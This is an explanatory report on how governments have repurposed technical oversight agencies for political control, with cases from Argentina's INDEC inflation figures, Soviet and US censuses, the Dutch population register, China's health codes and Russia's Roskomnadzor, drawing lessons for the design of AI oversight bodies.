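# When technical oversight agencies are used for political control: historical cases and lessons for AI oversight

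## What does it mean to repurpose a technical oversight agency?

Governments leave much of their technical work to specialised public bodies. Statistical offices count the population, telecommunications regulators license broadcasters, health agencies trace infections, and inspectors visit weapons sites. Most people accept these bodies' decisions because they trust their expertise. Rulers have sometimes used that trust, and the powers that come with it, for political ends. The same problem could now arise with the public bodies that governments began setting up in 2023 to test artificial intelligence (AI) models.

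Zhengzhou, the capital of China's Henan province, provided a small, clear example in June 2022. Four rural banks in the province had blocked withdrawals, and depositors were travelling to the city to protest. Officials gave 1,317 depositors a red code in the app that controlled people's movement during the COVID-19 epidemic, according to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*. Only infected people and their close contacts should have received red codes. The authorities punished five officials, Reuters reported in *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors* (2022).

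The case casts doubt on a common assumption in debates about AI regulation, that an agency staffed by experts and charged with safety stays out of politics. Supporters of such agencies tend to express this as a hope. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), hopes for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" who serve the public. Mukunda (2026), in *AI has no future without credible regulation*, expects better rules from "an apolitical expert agency" than from any other source, but fears that the United States can no longer build one.

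That fear comes from *Trump v. Slaughter*, the June 2026 Supreme Court ruling that lets the president fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer-protection regulator, at will. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in her dissent that Congress had created many such agencies to make decisions based on nonpartisan expertise and technical knowledge (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The majority doubted that independence leads to such decisions. According to the official summary of *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), freedom from the president does not lead to "a promised land of technocratic governance" and often results only in more obedience to Congress.

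AI threatens the income of lawyers, teachers, doctors, media companies and others. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that weighing their interests against everyone else's is political work that belongs to legislatures. If that is right, a central AI regulator does political work from its first day, whoever runs it.

### Repurposing and its neighbours

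A *technical oversight agency* is a public body whose authority rests on expertise and whose stated task is to measure, license, test, inspect or protect. *Repurposing* means using such an agency's powers, data or reputation, against or beyond its stated task, to keep rulers in power or to silence, track or punish people. By this definition, a health department that follows dissidents has been repurposed, but a secret police force that does so has not, because that is the job its founders gave it. Repurposing can be legal, since a compliant legislature can authorise almost anything.

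*Regulatory capture* is control of an agency by the industry it regulates. Mukunda's example is Boeing, which lobbied for looser oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration before two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. That sequence suggests capture, but *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a stricter standard. It requires an account of the public interest that critics could prove wrong, evidence that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and evidence of deliberate industry action that plausibly caused part of the shift.

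The same test works for repurposing if a ruler takes the industry's place. It requires showing what the agency's task was, how its conduct departed from that task, and what someone in power did to cause the departure. Carpenter and Moss also insist that capture comes in degrees, and that a partly captured regulator may still do more good than none. Repurposing can also be partial. For example, the health code remained a major tool of China's COVID-19 policy while officials in one city misused it.

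Capture and repurposing can also be hard to tell apart as they happen. Critics of the US AI testing centre told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise its decisions, and also that officials might soften its findings in deference to technology companies. Softening findings to please a developer would be capture, while softening them to help a president win an election would be repurposing. A president who owed the developer a favour could have findings softened for both reasons.

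Lawful policy direction is harder to distinguish from repurposing, because it too comes from rulers. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He gave his reasons in public, complaining of "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Elected governments are entitled to make such decisions, even bad ones. The Supreme Court's majority relied on James Madison's argument that officers should depend on the president, and the president on the community. On that view, an agency that no elected official can direct is itself a problem.

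A workable distinction is between setting an agency's priorities and dictating its results. An elected government may direct an agency by deciding what it tests, how strictly it regulates, and which problems it leaves alone. The government goes beyond direction when it tells the agency what a test found or picks out a critic for it to pursue. Some instructions are harder to classify. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal story that US officials told the AI testing centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order. A pause on all reports looks like direction, but withholding one report because it would embarrass the president would go beyond it. Outsiders who see only that no reports are being published cannot tell which has happened.

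The rule that the Court struck down in *Slaughter* allowed the president to dismiss an FTC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A rule like this, which permits dismissal for misconduct or neglect but not for disagreement, is called a *for-cause removal protection*. It is part of an agency's *formal independence*, the protections it has on paper, which may also include fixed terms and its own budget. *Actual independence* is how far the agency decides without political instruction in practice, and it can be greater or less than the agency's formal independence.

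An agency can produce a wrong result by honest error, without any ruler's involvement. If a laboratory mixes up two samples and a healthy traveller's code turns red, that traveller sees the same thing the Zhengzhou depositors saw. The pattern in the depositors' case pointed to manipulation, because they shared a bank and not an exposure to the virus, and investigators then found that two officials had ordered the change. Carpenter and Moss list mistakes, coincidence and bureaucratic drift among the innocent explanations that an accuser has to rule out, and anyone alleging repurposing has to do the same.

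### Five ways of taking control

Replacing people is the most familiar way for a ruler to get an agency to act against its task. A minister appoints a loyal head, dismisses an uncooperative one or leaves the post empty, and the remaining staff infer what is expected of them. The threat of dismissal alone can influence staff. Mukunda points to a US policy, now under challenge in court, that would let the administration strip 50,000 career civil servants of protection from dismissal. An engineer who found a favoured company's model unsafe could then lose their job for reporting it, and engineers who know this may soften their reports.

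Widening an agency's mandate keeps the staff in place but gives them new duties. For example, a licensing body that used to check technical standards might also be told to judge content. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops describes a related process, *function creep*, as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. An essay from the AI Now Institute cites that definition and argues that such change is how algorithmic systems normally operate. Function creep can happen without anyone intending it. A ruler who wants a wider mandate can exploit creep that has already begun, because each step looks small.

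Adding tools means giving the agency new technical or legal powers, such as the power to enter premises or a switch that blocks a service. Its mandate may stay the same. For example, a health department that could previously only issue advice can stop a demonstration once it is able to keep people off trains by turning their health codes red. Its officials may have asked for this tool only to control infection.

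Redirecting data means giving information that an agency collected for one task to someone who will use it for another. The usual legal barrier is *purpose limitation*, a rule that information collected for one purpose may not be used for another. In Zhengzhou, someone had to match the banks' customers to their health codes, and the official announcement did not explain how the customers' details had leaked or how the officials obtained them. Ball raises the same worry about AI, where companies would have to trust that neither the AI regulator nor another agency with access to its files would use their information against them.

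In October 2026 the US administration was planning to move three senior officials of its AI testing centre to the White House, where they would report to the president's science and cyber advisers, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a story in The Information. A month later, ABC News carried an Associated Press account in which two former officials described informal reporting to a White House office. This change in who the centre reports to brings its test results closer to people with a political stake in them, even if it looks like mere office politics. Some observers also expect it to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, and they may be right.

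None of these five changes is an abuse in itself. New governments appoint new directors, parliaments widen mandates, and ministries reorganise. The changes give a ruler the means to use an agency for political control, but whether the agency has been repurposed depends on how the ruler then uses it.

### Four uses

Each use draws on something different that the agency has. *Privileged access*, in the last row of the table, is entry to places, data or systems that inspectors get because of their oversight work and others do not have.

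| Use | What it draws on | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| False findings | Reputation | The agency publishes a figure or test result that its staff know to be wrong, or hides a true one, and people believe it because of who issued it |
| Censorship | Power to license or approve | The agency refuses, delays or withdraws permission because rulers dislike the content |
| Finding and punishing people | Records, and powers over individuals | Officials pick out opponents or a disfavoured group in the files and act against them |
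| Passing privileged access to security services | Entry granted for inspection | Inspectors, or agents posing as inspectors, collect intelligence or open a way in for others |

An agency can censor most easily if it conducts *pre-release review*, in which a public body examines a text, product or model before the public can have it. Officials can then block material simply by withholding approval, whereas without such review they have to chase material already in circulation.

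The uses also differ in how many people must cooperate and how soon anyone notices. A false statistic usually has to get past professionals who can recognise it as false, any of whom might resign or talk, while copying a file may take only one clerk. The Zhengzhou depositors knew at once that something had happened because the red code appeared on their phones. But people may not learn for decades, if ever, that an agency secretly gave their records to a security service.

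### What an AI oversight body is

An *AI oversight body* is a public body that tests, reviews or approves AI models. Examples include the US centre in the Commerce Department, the UK AI Security Institute and the European Union's AI Office. They focus mainly on *frontier models*, the most capable AI models at a given time.

The US centre began as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It was renamed in 2025 and again in 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Much of its work depends on voluntary agreements that let it evaluate developers' models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and renegotiated ones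 with Anthropic and OpenAI. The centre also tests foreign models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that none of these responsibilities is fixed in law. This makes the centre weak and its task easy to change.

Oversight agencies mainly test and report. Fewer have a say over release, but governments that want one can use other powers to get it. In 2026, after Anthropic had described its Mythos model as too dangerous for public release, the Commerce Department used an export-control order to force the company to pull both Mythos and its public version, Fable (KQ2). OpenAI received a White House request at about that time to limit its strongest model to partners that the government had approved. The power came from trade law and the presidency, not from the testing centre, which has no such power of its own.

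How much access an oversight body gets depends on its design. An intrusive design might give it unrestricted access to a company's models, including the *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever holds the weights can run, copy and alter the model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a paper on monitoring AI chips, acknowledges that a government body with such oversight could learn a great deal about companies and the population, and could use it for surveillance and control. The paper calls the added effect unclear because governments already conduct so much digital surveillance. That caution is fair, but it applies only to surveillance, not to false findings or censorship.

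### What case histories can establish

No AI oversight body has existed for long, so most of the evidence has to come from older agencies. A single well-documented case is enough to prove that something is possible. If health officials have once used an infection-control system to stop a protest, such systems can be used for that purpose. A good case also shows the sequence of events, including who gave the order, which records they needed, who went along and who objected.

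Striking documents can still mislead. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, predicting that the commission it created would come to share the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one observer with a stake in the outcome expected capture. Similarly, a leaked memo in which a minister proposes to misuse an agency is evidence only of the proposal until somebody checks what the agency did.

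Case histories cannot show how often agencies are repurposed, because people record the notorious cases. An agency that does its job for fifty years produces no scandal, so a collection of scandals makes repurposing look more common than it is. Misuse that nobody discovers is also missing from the collection, which has the opposite effect. Finding out which error is larger requires studies that count across many agencies, including the uneventful ones. Case histories alone cannot establish causes either. If every repurposed agency had first lost its director, that would mean little without a count of the agencies that lost a director and carried on as before.

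## How have statistical offices been used to deceive the public and to find people?

A statistical office has two things a ruler may want, public trust in its figures and records of who lives where. People trust the figures because professionals with no obvious stake in them did the counting. Some governments have exploited that trust by publishing false numbers, and others have used the records to find people who had answered truthfully.

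### Argentina's inflation rate, 2007 to 2015

Argentina's national statistics institute, INDEC, had a good reputation until 2007. Its consumer price index (CPI), which tracks the cost of ordinary purchases, affected large sums of money. Unions used it in wage talks, officials derived the poverty line from it, and bonds linked to growth and inflation made up almost half of the country's foreign debt, according to MercoPress' *Argentina's statistics reliability again on the spotlight* (2008). By 2006 prices were rising quickly, and President Néstor Kirchner's wife, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, would run to succeed him in an election the next year.

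Guillermo Moreno, the secretary of internal trade, pressured Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician in charge of the index, although he had no formal authority over INDEC, which belonged to the Economy Ministry. Bevacqua says he wanted her to drop the decimals from the monthly rate instead of rounding it. *Argentina and the price of cooking the books, according to The Economist* (2012), a MercoPress reprint of the magazine's article, calculates that dropping the decimals from a monthly rate of 1.9% would reduce the compounded annual rate from 25.3% to 12.7%.

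The prosecutors who later took Moreno to court outlined their closing argument in *Alegato Causa N° 5197/2007 Manipulación de datos en el INDEC* (Luciani and Ipohorski Lenkiewicz, 2024). They describe what followed as eight months of harassment from outside INDEC and then a takeover from within. INDEC updated its estimate of each month's inflation weekly. For January 2007, the estimate was 1.5% in the first week and 2.1% in the second and third. Then Beatriz Paglieri, whom the prosecutors describe as Moreno's agent in the institute, arrived, and the third week's estimate fell from 2.1% to 1.5%. After the government had pushed out Bevacqua and her superior, Clyde Trabucchi, the fourth week's estimate was 1.1%, which INDEC published as the January figure on 5 February.

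The same week had two values, one from before Paglieri's arrival and one from after it, so new prices coming in would not explain the fall in the estimate. INDEC's technical staff also objected to the new method at the time. Kirchner signed a decree appointing Paglieri to Bevacqua's job, and the prosecutors name ten more people whom the government displaced, including INDEC's director. They also cite testimony from INDEC's computer staff about patches and upper limits added to the software. After these removals, new managers changed how the institute turned prices into an index. The US president dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2025, but a dismissal alone does not falsify statistics.

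Once in control, they kept the rate low in several ways. When a product's price jumped, INDEC took it out of the basket. Ana María Edwin, who ran the institute by 2012, defended this to The Economist by saying that poor people stop buying tomatoes when tomatoes become expensive. Proper indices do allow for such substitution, but under fixed rules that don't let statisticians remove a product just because its price has risen. INDEC also seems to have used prices that Moreno had agreed with retailers instead of those that shoppers paid. In early 2012 a union of INDEC employees showed that the institute was pricing a kilogram of beef at 11.92 pesos when shops charged 35, and bread at 3.51 when shops charged 7. Berumen and Beker's *Argentina. An update on credibility in CPI and other Official Statistics* reports these figures and adds that INDEC had stopped releasing prices for individual items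 in April 2008. After that, outsiders could no longer recalculate the index from its parts.

The gap grew quickly. The official inflation rate for 2007 was 8.5%, while the displaced staff estimated 22 to 26%. They had INDEC's data only up to September and projected the rest. By early 2012, INDEC reported that prices had risen 44% since the start of 2007. PriceStats, a company that builds indices from prices posted online, estimated a rise of 137%.

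A bondholder's loss follows from those two numbers. Suppose a bond was worth 100 pesos at the start of 2007 and its value rose with the official index. By early 2012 it was worth 144 pesos, but its owner needed 237 pesos to buy what 100 had bought in 2007. The bond had kept about 61% of its real value (144/237), and the government had saved the rest. Miguel Kiguel, a former finance secretary, estimated that the intervention had cut the national debt by $22 billion, according to GlobalCapital's 2011 account, *ARGENTINA*. By then the state pension system held most of the debt, so much of the loss fell on Argentines. Bevacqua recalled an official telling her that the aim was to underpay foreign bondholders, but she thought the 2007 election mattered more.

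Several independent checks support the unofficial inflation figures, which Edwin said were wrong. She believed INDEC had overstated inflation before 2007, perhaps to enrich holders of indexed bonds. A commission from the University of Buenos Aires compared INDEC's index with those of three provinces, Córdoba, Santa Fe and San Luis. Up to late 2006 the comparison gave an R² of 0.67, which means that one series accounted for 67% of the variation in the other. From then until February 2010 it gave 0.35. The commission also found that wages rose 80% between March 2007 and April 2010, while official prices rose 28%. Those figures imply a huge gain in living standards, which nobody in Argentina had noticed. The government's own conduct also suggests that official inflation was too low. In February 2011 the education ministry gave teachers a 30% raise, when official inflation was 10%.

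The government then penalized people who produced their own inflation figures. In February 2011 Moreno gave more than half a dozen consultancies 48 hours to explain their methods, and INDEC itself reviewed the replies. The government imposed fines of 500,000 pesos, about US$125,000, under a consumer-protection law dating from the last years of the military dictatorship, as the American Statistical Association (2012) told the US State Department. It also fined Bevacqua, who was by then publishing her own index. The consultancies stopped publishing their estimates, but some passed them privately to members of Congress, who announced the average without naming anyone. Around the same time, almost a hundred women in poor districts of greater Buenos Aires were collecting prices from 330 shops a month. In April 2012 they measured a price increase of 4.58%, while the official figure was 0.8%.

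Foreign institutions responded slowly. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) spent years noting Argentina's lack of progress before its board censured the country in February 2013 for inaccurate inflation and growth data, the first such censure in the Fund's history. INDEC launched a new national index a year later, but its figures soon fell below private estimates again. INDEC stopped publishing poverty figures after reporting a rate of 4.7% for the first half of 2013.

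The manipulation ended with a change of government in December 2015. President Mauricio Macri declared a statistical emergency and put Jorge Todesca, whose consultancy Moreno had fined, in charge of INDEC. For several months the institute published no price index of its own and referred users to provincial ones, until a new index was ready in June 2016. That September it reported a poverty rate of 32.2%. The previously reported rate was 4.7%, but INDEC had changed its method, so the difference does not measure the change in poverty. The IMF lifted its censure in November. The recovery was quick, taking less than a year, but it depended on voters removing the government that had manipulated the statistics.

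The courts took much longer. In August 2024 a federal court gave Moreno a suspended three-year sentence and barred him from office for six years. It also convicted Paglieri and acquitted two lower-ranking employees, according to MercoPress' *Former CFK Trade Secretary handed down 3-yr sentence* (2024). An appeals court later upheld Moreno's sentence, which was for abuse of authority and destroying public records, Cholila Online (2025) reported. Prosecutors had also charged him with falsifying public documents, and because he was not convicted of that, Moreno claims the judges found the statistics correct. That does not follow, since a court can decline to convict someone of forgery without finding that an index is accurate, but the conviction is narrower than the headlines suggested. Moreno can also point to a civil case in which a federal administrative appeals court upheld INDEC's measurements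 against a holder of indexed bonds, as El Cronista reported.

The conviction may be overturned. Petrillo's *INDEC* reports that in July 2026 the same appeals court, with a different majority, ordered the trial court to reconsider whether the case had exceeded its time limit. In September the judges refused to let the prosecutor appeal that order to the Supreme Court, according to MDZ Online's *Casación rechazó un recurso fiscal*. Nobody has a final criminal conviction for the January 2007 figure, nineteen years after it.

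### Were Argentines fooled?

The official figures mostly did not deceive the public, at least about inflation. *Learning from Potentially-Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) examined this in two ways, first with a monthly household survey covering nearly the whole period. People's expectations tracked the unofficial indices, which ran about ten percentage points above the official rate.

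That result fits two explanations. People might have ignored INDEC, or they might have listened and adjusted its figure upward. To find out which, the researchers ran an experiment within a regular opinion poll in 2012, with 3,138 responses. They showed participants different inflation estimates from official or unofficial sources, then asked what they thought inflation was and would be. If people ignored INDEC, its figure would not have changed their answers, and if they trusted it, an official 10% would have changed them as much as an unofficial 10%. According to the summary in UCLA Anderson Review's *Citizens Are Not Fooled by Fake Statistics*, an official 10% had the same effect as an unofficial 20%, and an official 20% the same effect as an unofficial 30%, so people were correcting the official figure by about the right amount.

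The experiment is good evidence because the researchers varied the numbers themselves. Cavallo co-founded PriceStats, which gives him an interest in alternative price data, though the experiment does not depend on his company's figures being right. But Argentines were unusually well placed to correct the official inflation rate. They shopped every week and had lived through hyperinflation. The bias had stayed near ten points for years, and private estimates had told them how large it was. The fines on consultancies therefore threatened the information people needed to make the correction. Few households could have corrected the poverty rate in a similar way. Knowing the true inflation rate did not help bondholders either, because their contracts used the official index.

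### The census that Stalin annulled

The Soviet government hid the accurate results of its 1937 census and later published a doubtful population figure. The census, taken on the night of 6 January, counted about 162 million people. Planners had expected around 180 million, and Stalin had announced 168 million for the end of 1933. The shortfall was largely due to deaths that officials had never registered, above all from the famine of 1932 and 1933, and to births that had not happened. The census also found that more than half of those aged 16 and over said they were believers, despite years of antireligious campaigns.

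*The 1937 Census and the Limits of Stalinist Rule* (Catherine Merridale, 1996) describes what happened to the statisticians who tried to explain the census's unexpected total. Mikhail Kurman, a senior demographer, wrote to his superiors that the registration of deaths had been incomplete. The police arrested him in March. In September the government declared the census defective, blamed crude violations of statistical science, and sealed the results. Ivan Kraval, the head of the statistical administration, and Olimpii Kvitkin, who had run the census, were shot, while Kurman was sent to the camps and survived.

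A second census followed in January 1939. That March, before the statisticians had finished their work, Stalin told a party congress that the country had 170 million people. The published total was 170.6 million. Demographers who later gained access to the archives concluded that officials had padded it, probably by one to three million. Stalin would not have needed to dictate the figure to the new census staff, because they knew what had happened to their predecessors.

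Other governments have punished statisticians for accurate figures with less violence. Greece, for example, prosecuted the official who had corrected its deficit figures. Displaced INDEC staff in Buenos Aires could stand outside the agency's building and announce their own inflation estimate, despite some bullying, but terror made that impossible in Moscow in 1937. Soviet citizens also couldn't check the official population figure against their own experience, as Argentines could check inflation against the prices they paid each week. Researchers gained access to the 1937 census results only around 1990.

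### Estimating exaggeration from space

Argentina and the Soviet Union are notorious cases, so they reveal little about how often governments falsify figures. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Luis Martinez (2022) looked for exaggeration across 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. He compared each country's reported gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything its economy produces, with the light that satellites recorded there at night. Night light is a useful check because it generally increases as an economy grows, and finance ministries don't control the satellites.

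Suppose that when lights grow by 1%, true GDP grows by *b*%. An honest government reports *b*%. A government that inflates its growth by a share *s* reports (1 + *s*) × *b*% for the same change in lights. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 1 + *s*, even though nobody has observed true GDP. Martinez used Freedom House's ratings of political rights and civil liberties to measure how authoritarian each country was, and he compared changes within countries over time so that permanent differences between them would not affect the result. He found that the same growth in lights went with more reported GDP growth in more authoritarian countries. He estimated that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%, so true growth of 3% would be reported as roughly 4%. After twenty years, the economy would have grown by 81%, but official figures would show growth of about 121%.

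All of this depends on *b* being the same under both kinds of government, and it might not be. An autocracy that grows by building steel mills or pumping oil could add output with less extra light than a democracy that grows by building suburbs. Its reported growth would then look exaggerated even if it was accurate. The satellite sensors of that period also could not register any increase in brightness above a maximum level, which was a problem in very bright places.

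Martinez tested many such explanations, including differences in economic structure, development and statistical capacity, and the pattern persisted. His better evidence concerns incentives. Poor countries lose access to cheap World Bank loans once their income passes a threshold, which gives them a reason not to look richer than they are. The extra reported growth in autocracies appears after they lose eligibility, and it is concentrated in the parts of GDP that rest on government information and that outsiders seldom verify. Differences in industry or street lighting would not easily produce both patterns. Still, the 35% figure is an average that relies on a good deal of modelling, and it cannot show that any one country manipulated its statistics. An autocracy's growth figures can also be wrong without an order from the top, for instance because provincial officials exaggerate to win promotion.

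### The Dutch population register

A government that wants to find people needs accurate records, and before the Second World War the Netherlands had some of the best in Europe. From 1936 every municipality kept a card in a uniform format for each resident, which recorded the person's religion and followed them from town to town. Jacobus Lentz, the civil servant who ran the national inspectorate of population registers, was proud of the system and wanted to add an identity card. The Dutch cabinet rejected the proposal in early 1940, arguing that such a card would treat every citizen as a potential criminal.

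After Germany invaded in May 1940, Lentz offered the occupiers his identity card design, and they accepted it. The card carried a photograph and fingerprints and was very hard to forge, and a central file in The Hague held a matching record for each card. In January 1941 the occupiers ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. About 160,000 people registered, and the Germans classed some 140,000 of them as full Jews. Refusing was dangerous, partly because municipal clerks already had a card listing each person's religion. In May 1941, Amsterdam's statistical office produced a map of where Jews lived in the city, with one dot for every ten Jews. Deportations to the death camps began in July 1942.

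The Dutch register fits the definition of repurposing, although the agency barely changed. Lentz kept his post, and his staff went on doing the same technical work with new categories and a new recipient. No evidence suggests that the people who put religion on the cards in the 1930s meant any harm, but there was no way to withdraw the answers.

People at the time thought the records mattered. In March 1943 a resistance group disguised as policemen set fire to the Amsterdam population registry. The fire destroyed only a minority of the cards, and the Germans shot twelve of those involved. In April 1944, months after the last large deportations of Jews had ended, British aircraft bombed the building in The Hague that housed the identity-card file, killing dozens of people.

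### Did good registers raise the death toll?

About three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died in the Holocaust, a far higher share than in neighbouring countries. In *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001), a survey of how governments have used population data in human rights abuses, the statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson treated the Dutch registration system as one likely reason for the difference. The comparison with Belgium and France seems to support this explanation at first.

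| | Netherlands | Belgium | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jews in the country, 1940 | about 140,000 | about 66,000 | about 320,000 |
| Share killed | about 75% | about 40% | about 25% |
| Religion in pre-war population records | Yes | No | No |
| Start of wartime registration of Jews | January 1941 | October 1940 | Autumn 1940, in the occupied zone |
| Who governed | German civilian commissioner, with a strong SS | German army | German army in the north, with a French government at Vichy |

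The fourth row weakens the argument, because Belgium and France had no religious data to hand over and the occupiers still got lists of Jews, a few months earlier than in the Netherlands. In the Paris region about 150,000 people registered in October 1940, and the police turned the forms into a card index that they used for the mass arrests of July 1942. Leaving religion out of peacetime records may still have made the lists less complete, since a Jew in Brussels who did not register at the town hall had less reason to fear that a clerk would notice.

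There are also many rival explanations. *Comparing the Persecution of the Jews in the Netherlands, France and Belgium* (Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller, 2012) puts most weight on how the occupiers organised the deportations. In the Netherlands the German police had more freedom to act and kept the trains running steadily. In France they relied on French police, and the Vichy government became less cooperative after bishops protested in the summer of 1942. Timing also mattered, because large networks for hiding people grew up when young men began to evade forced labour in Germany, which happened earlier in Belgium and France than in the Netherlands. By the time Dutch hiding places were plentiful, most of the deportation trains had left. France was also larger, with more remote country and borders with Switzerland and Spain.

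Differences within each country show how much these other factors mattered. The same registration order applied throughout Belgium, but the Germans deported roughly two thirds of the Jews in Antwerp and little more than a third of those in Brussels. Antwerp's police took part in the round-ups, while the Brussels mayors had refused even to hand out yellow stars. In *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, Marnix Croes (2006) found similarly wide gaps between Dutch provinces, with about a fifth of Jews surviving in some and about half in others. He linked these gaps partly to how hard the local German police and their Dutch helpers hunted for people in hiding. Robert Braun (2016) found that Jews had better chances near churches of a local religious minority, whose members were better placed to organise rescue in secret.

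The register probably still raised the Dutch death toll, but nobody can say by how much. Comparing provinces cannot measure its effect, because every Dutch province had the same kind of cards. The three countries differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to isolate it. The most plausible harm would not show up in counts of registered Jews. Anyone in hiding needed false papers, and Lentz's identity card, with a duplicate record in The Hague, made false papers poor protection. The claim that the register explains the difference between 75% and 25% goes well beyond the evidence.

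### The US census and Japanese Americans

In the United States, the 1929 act that governed the 1940 census allowed only sworn employees to examine individual returns and barred the Census Bureau from publishing anything that identified a person. President Franklin Roosevelt had promised in his census proclamation that nobody could be harmed by answering.

Within days of Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the Census Bureau was publishing counts of Japanese Americans by city and county. On 19 February 1942 Roosevelt signed the order that allowed the army to remove people from the West Coast, and the Bureau soon sent one of its senior statisticians, Calvert Dedrick, to help the army in San Francisco. *After Pearl Harbor* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2000) traces this work through the archives. The Bureau supplied counts for small areas, in some cities down to the block, which let the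 army divide the coast into 108 zones of about a thousand people each and empty them one at a time. The army removed more than 110,000 people, about two thirds of them American citizens. The general in charge, John DeWitt, later described the census as the most important single source of information before the removal.

The small-area counts were probably legal. The law protected individuals' answers, and a count of forty people on a block does not identify any of them. But soldiers could use that count to decide which blocks to visit and to check whether anyone had failed to appear. In January 1942 the Bureau's director, J. C. Capt, told his advisory committee that, although the law made individual information confidential, he would help the military check on individuals if it found people missing.

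Congress soon removed the legal obstacle with the Second War Powers Act of 27 March 1942, which let the Secretary of Commerce give other government agencies any census information, including names, for use in the war. In August 1943 the Treasury, which was responsible for the president's safety, asked for a list of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The Bureau took about a week to produce a list of 79 people, with their addresses, ages and occupations. Seltzer and Anderson published the documents in *Census Confidentiality under the Second War Powers Act* (2007). The disclosure was lawful under the Act but would have been a crime two years earlier. The special power lapsed in 1947, and the present census law, which dates from 1954, again forbids such disclosure.

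Seltzer and Anderson have not shown that the Census Bureau handed over names for the removal itself in 1942. The army may not have needed them. Once it posted its orders, families had to report to control stations and register, and nearly all did. The Federal Bureau of Investigation had been arresting community leaders from its own lists since the night of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The removal would very likely have happened without census data, though more slowly and less thoroughly.

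For decades, Census Bureau officials cited the Second World War as proof of their firmness, saying the Bureau had refused the military's request for names. After Seltzer and Anderson's first paper, Kenneth Prewitt, the director in 2000, apologised for the Bureau's part in the removal of Japanese Americans. Opponents still referred to the episode when the US government tried to add a citizenship question to the census, an effort that ended in 2019.

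### What outsiders can check

Critics of INDEC, Argentina's statistics office, could check its inflation figures without access to the agency because anyone can observe prices. A false inflation rate won't match shop receipts, provincial indices and wage settlements. To hide the mismatch, a government would have to falsify all of these or silence everyone who collects them, and Argentina's government could not fine a company based in the United States. Even though the 1939 Soviet census total was padded, the American demographer Frank Lorimer was able to estimate in 1946, from the published censuses alone, that the Soviet population had lost around five million people to abnormal mortality since 1926. Outside checks work best on things that many people can observe, but they give a range rather than an exact figure and can come too late to help people who relied on the false numbers, such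 as bondholders.

An official can copy a list of names without outsiders noticing. The register and the published tables remain accurate, and the 79 people in Washington had no way of knowing that the Treasury had their addresses. Sometimes the victims find out, as Dutch Jews did when the occupiers openly ordered them to register. Otherwise the evidence exists only in the files of the agencies that made and received the copy, and those agencies decide whether to keep it and who may see it. In the American case the letters happened to survive, and two researchers found them 64 years later.

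## How did telecom regulators become censors?

Two radio transmitters on the same frequency interfere with each other, so nearly every country has an agency that assigns frequencies and licenses the companies that use them, as the Federal Communications Commission does in the United States. The work is mostly engineering and paperwork. But internet providers also need a licence to operate, which gives the agency power over every network in the country. Russia's government used that power to build a system that can slow or block websites nationwide from a central point. Turkey's government started with a wiretapping office and reached a similar result.

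### From licences to a blocklist

A presidential decree created the Russian regulator Roskomnadzor, or the Federal Service for Supervision of Communications, Information Technology and Mass Media, in December 2008. It belongs to what is now the Ministry of Digital Development. Its inspectors checked that telecom companies complied with their licences, and a state enterprise under its control, the General Radio Frequency Centre, policed the radio spectrum. Roskomnadzor also supervised the press and licensed broadcasters.

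In July 2012, after a winter of large protests over election fraud, Russia's parliament passed a law that required Roskomnadzor to keep a register of banned websites. The law's stated purpose was to protect children from sexual abuse images, drug recipes and descriptions of suicide methods. Under the procedure described in *Decentralized Control* (Ramesh, Sundara Raman and colleagues, 2020), Roskomnadzor notified the site's owner and its hosting company, who had three days to remove the material. If they did not, the agency added the site to the register, and every internet provider in the country had to block it by whatever method the provider chose.

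The researchers obtained copies of the blocklist that Roskomnadzor had digitally signed, so they knew what the state meant to block. On 24 April 2019 the list contained 132,798 website names and 324,695 IP addresses. These totals overstate the list's effect, because about a quarter of the named sites no longer responded from anywhere, and many entries were gambling sites with no political content.

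The political entries came through a second law, which President Vladimir Putin signed in December 2013. It let the prosecutor general demand, without a court order, that calls for riots, "extremism" or unauthorised rallies be blocked immediately. In March 2014, as Russia annexed Crimea, Roskomnadzor used the law to block three opposition news sites and opposition politician Alexei Navalny's blog. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2020, in *OOO Flavus and Others v. Russia*, that the authorities had blocked the entire news sites without identifying the offending pages. Prosecutors chose the targets, and Roskomnadzor already had a list that every provider had to obey.

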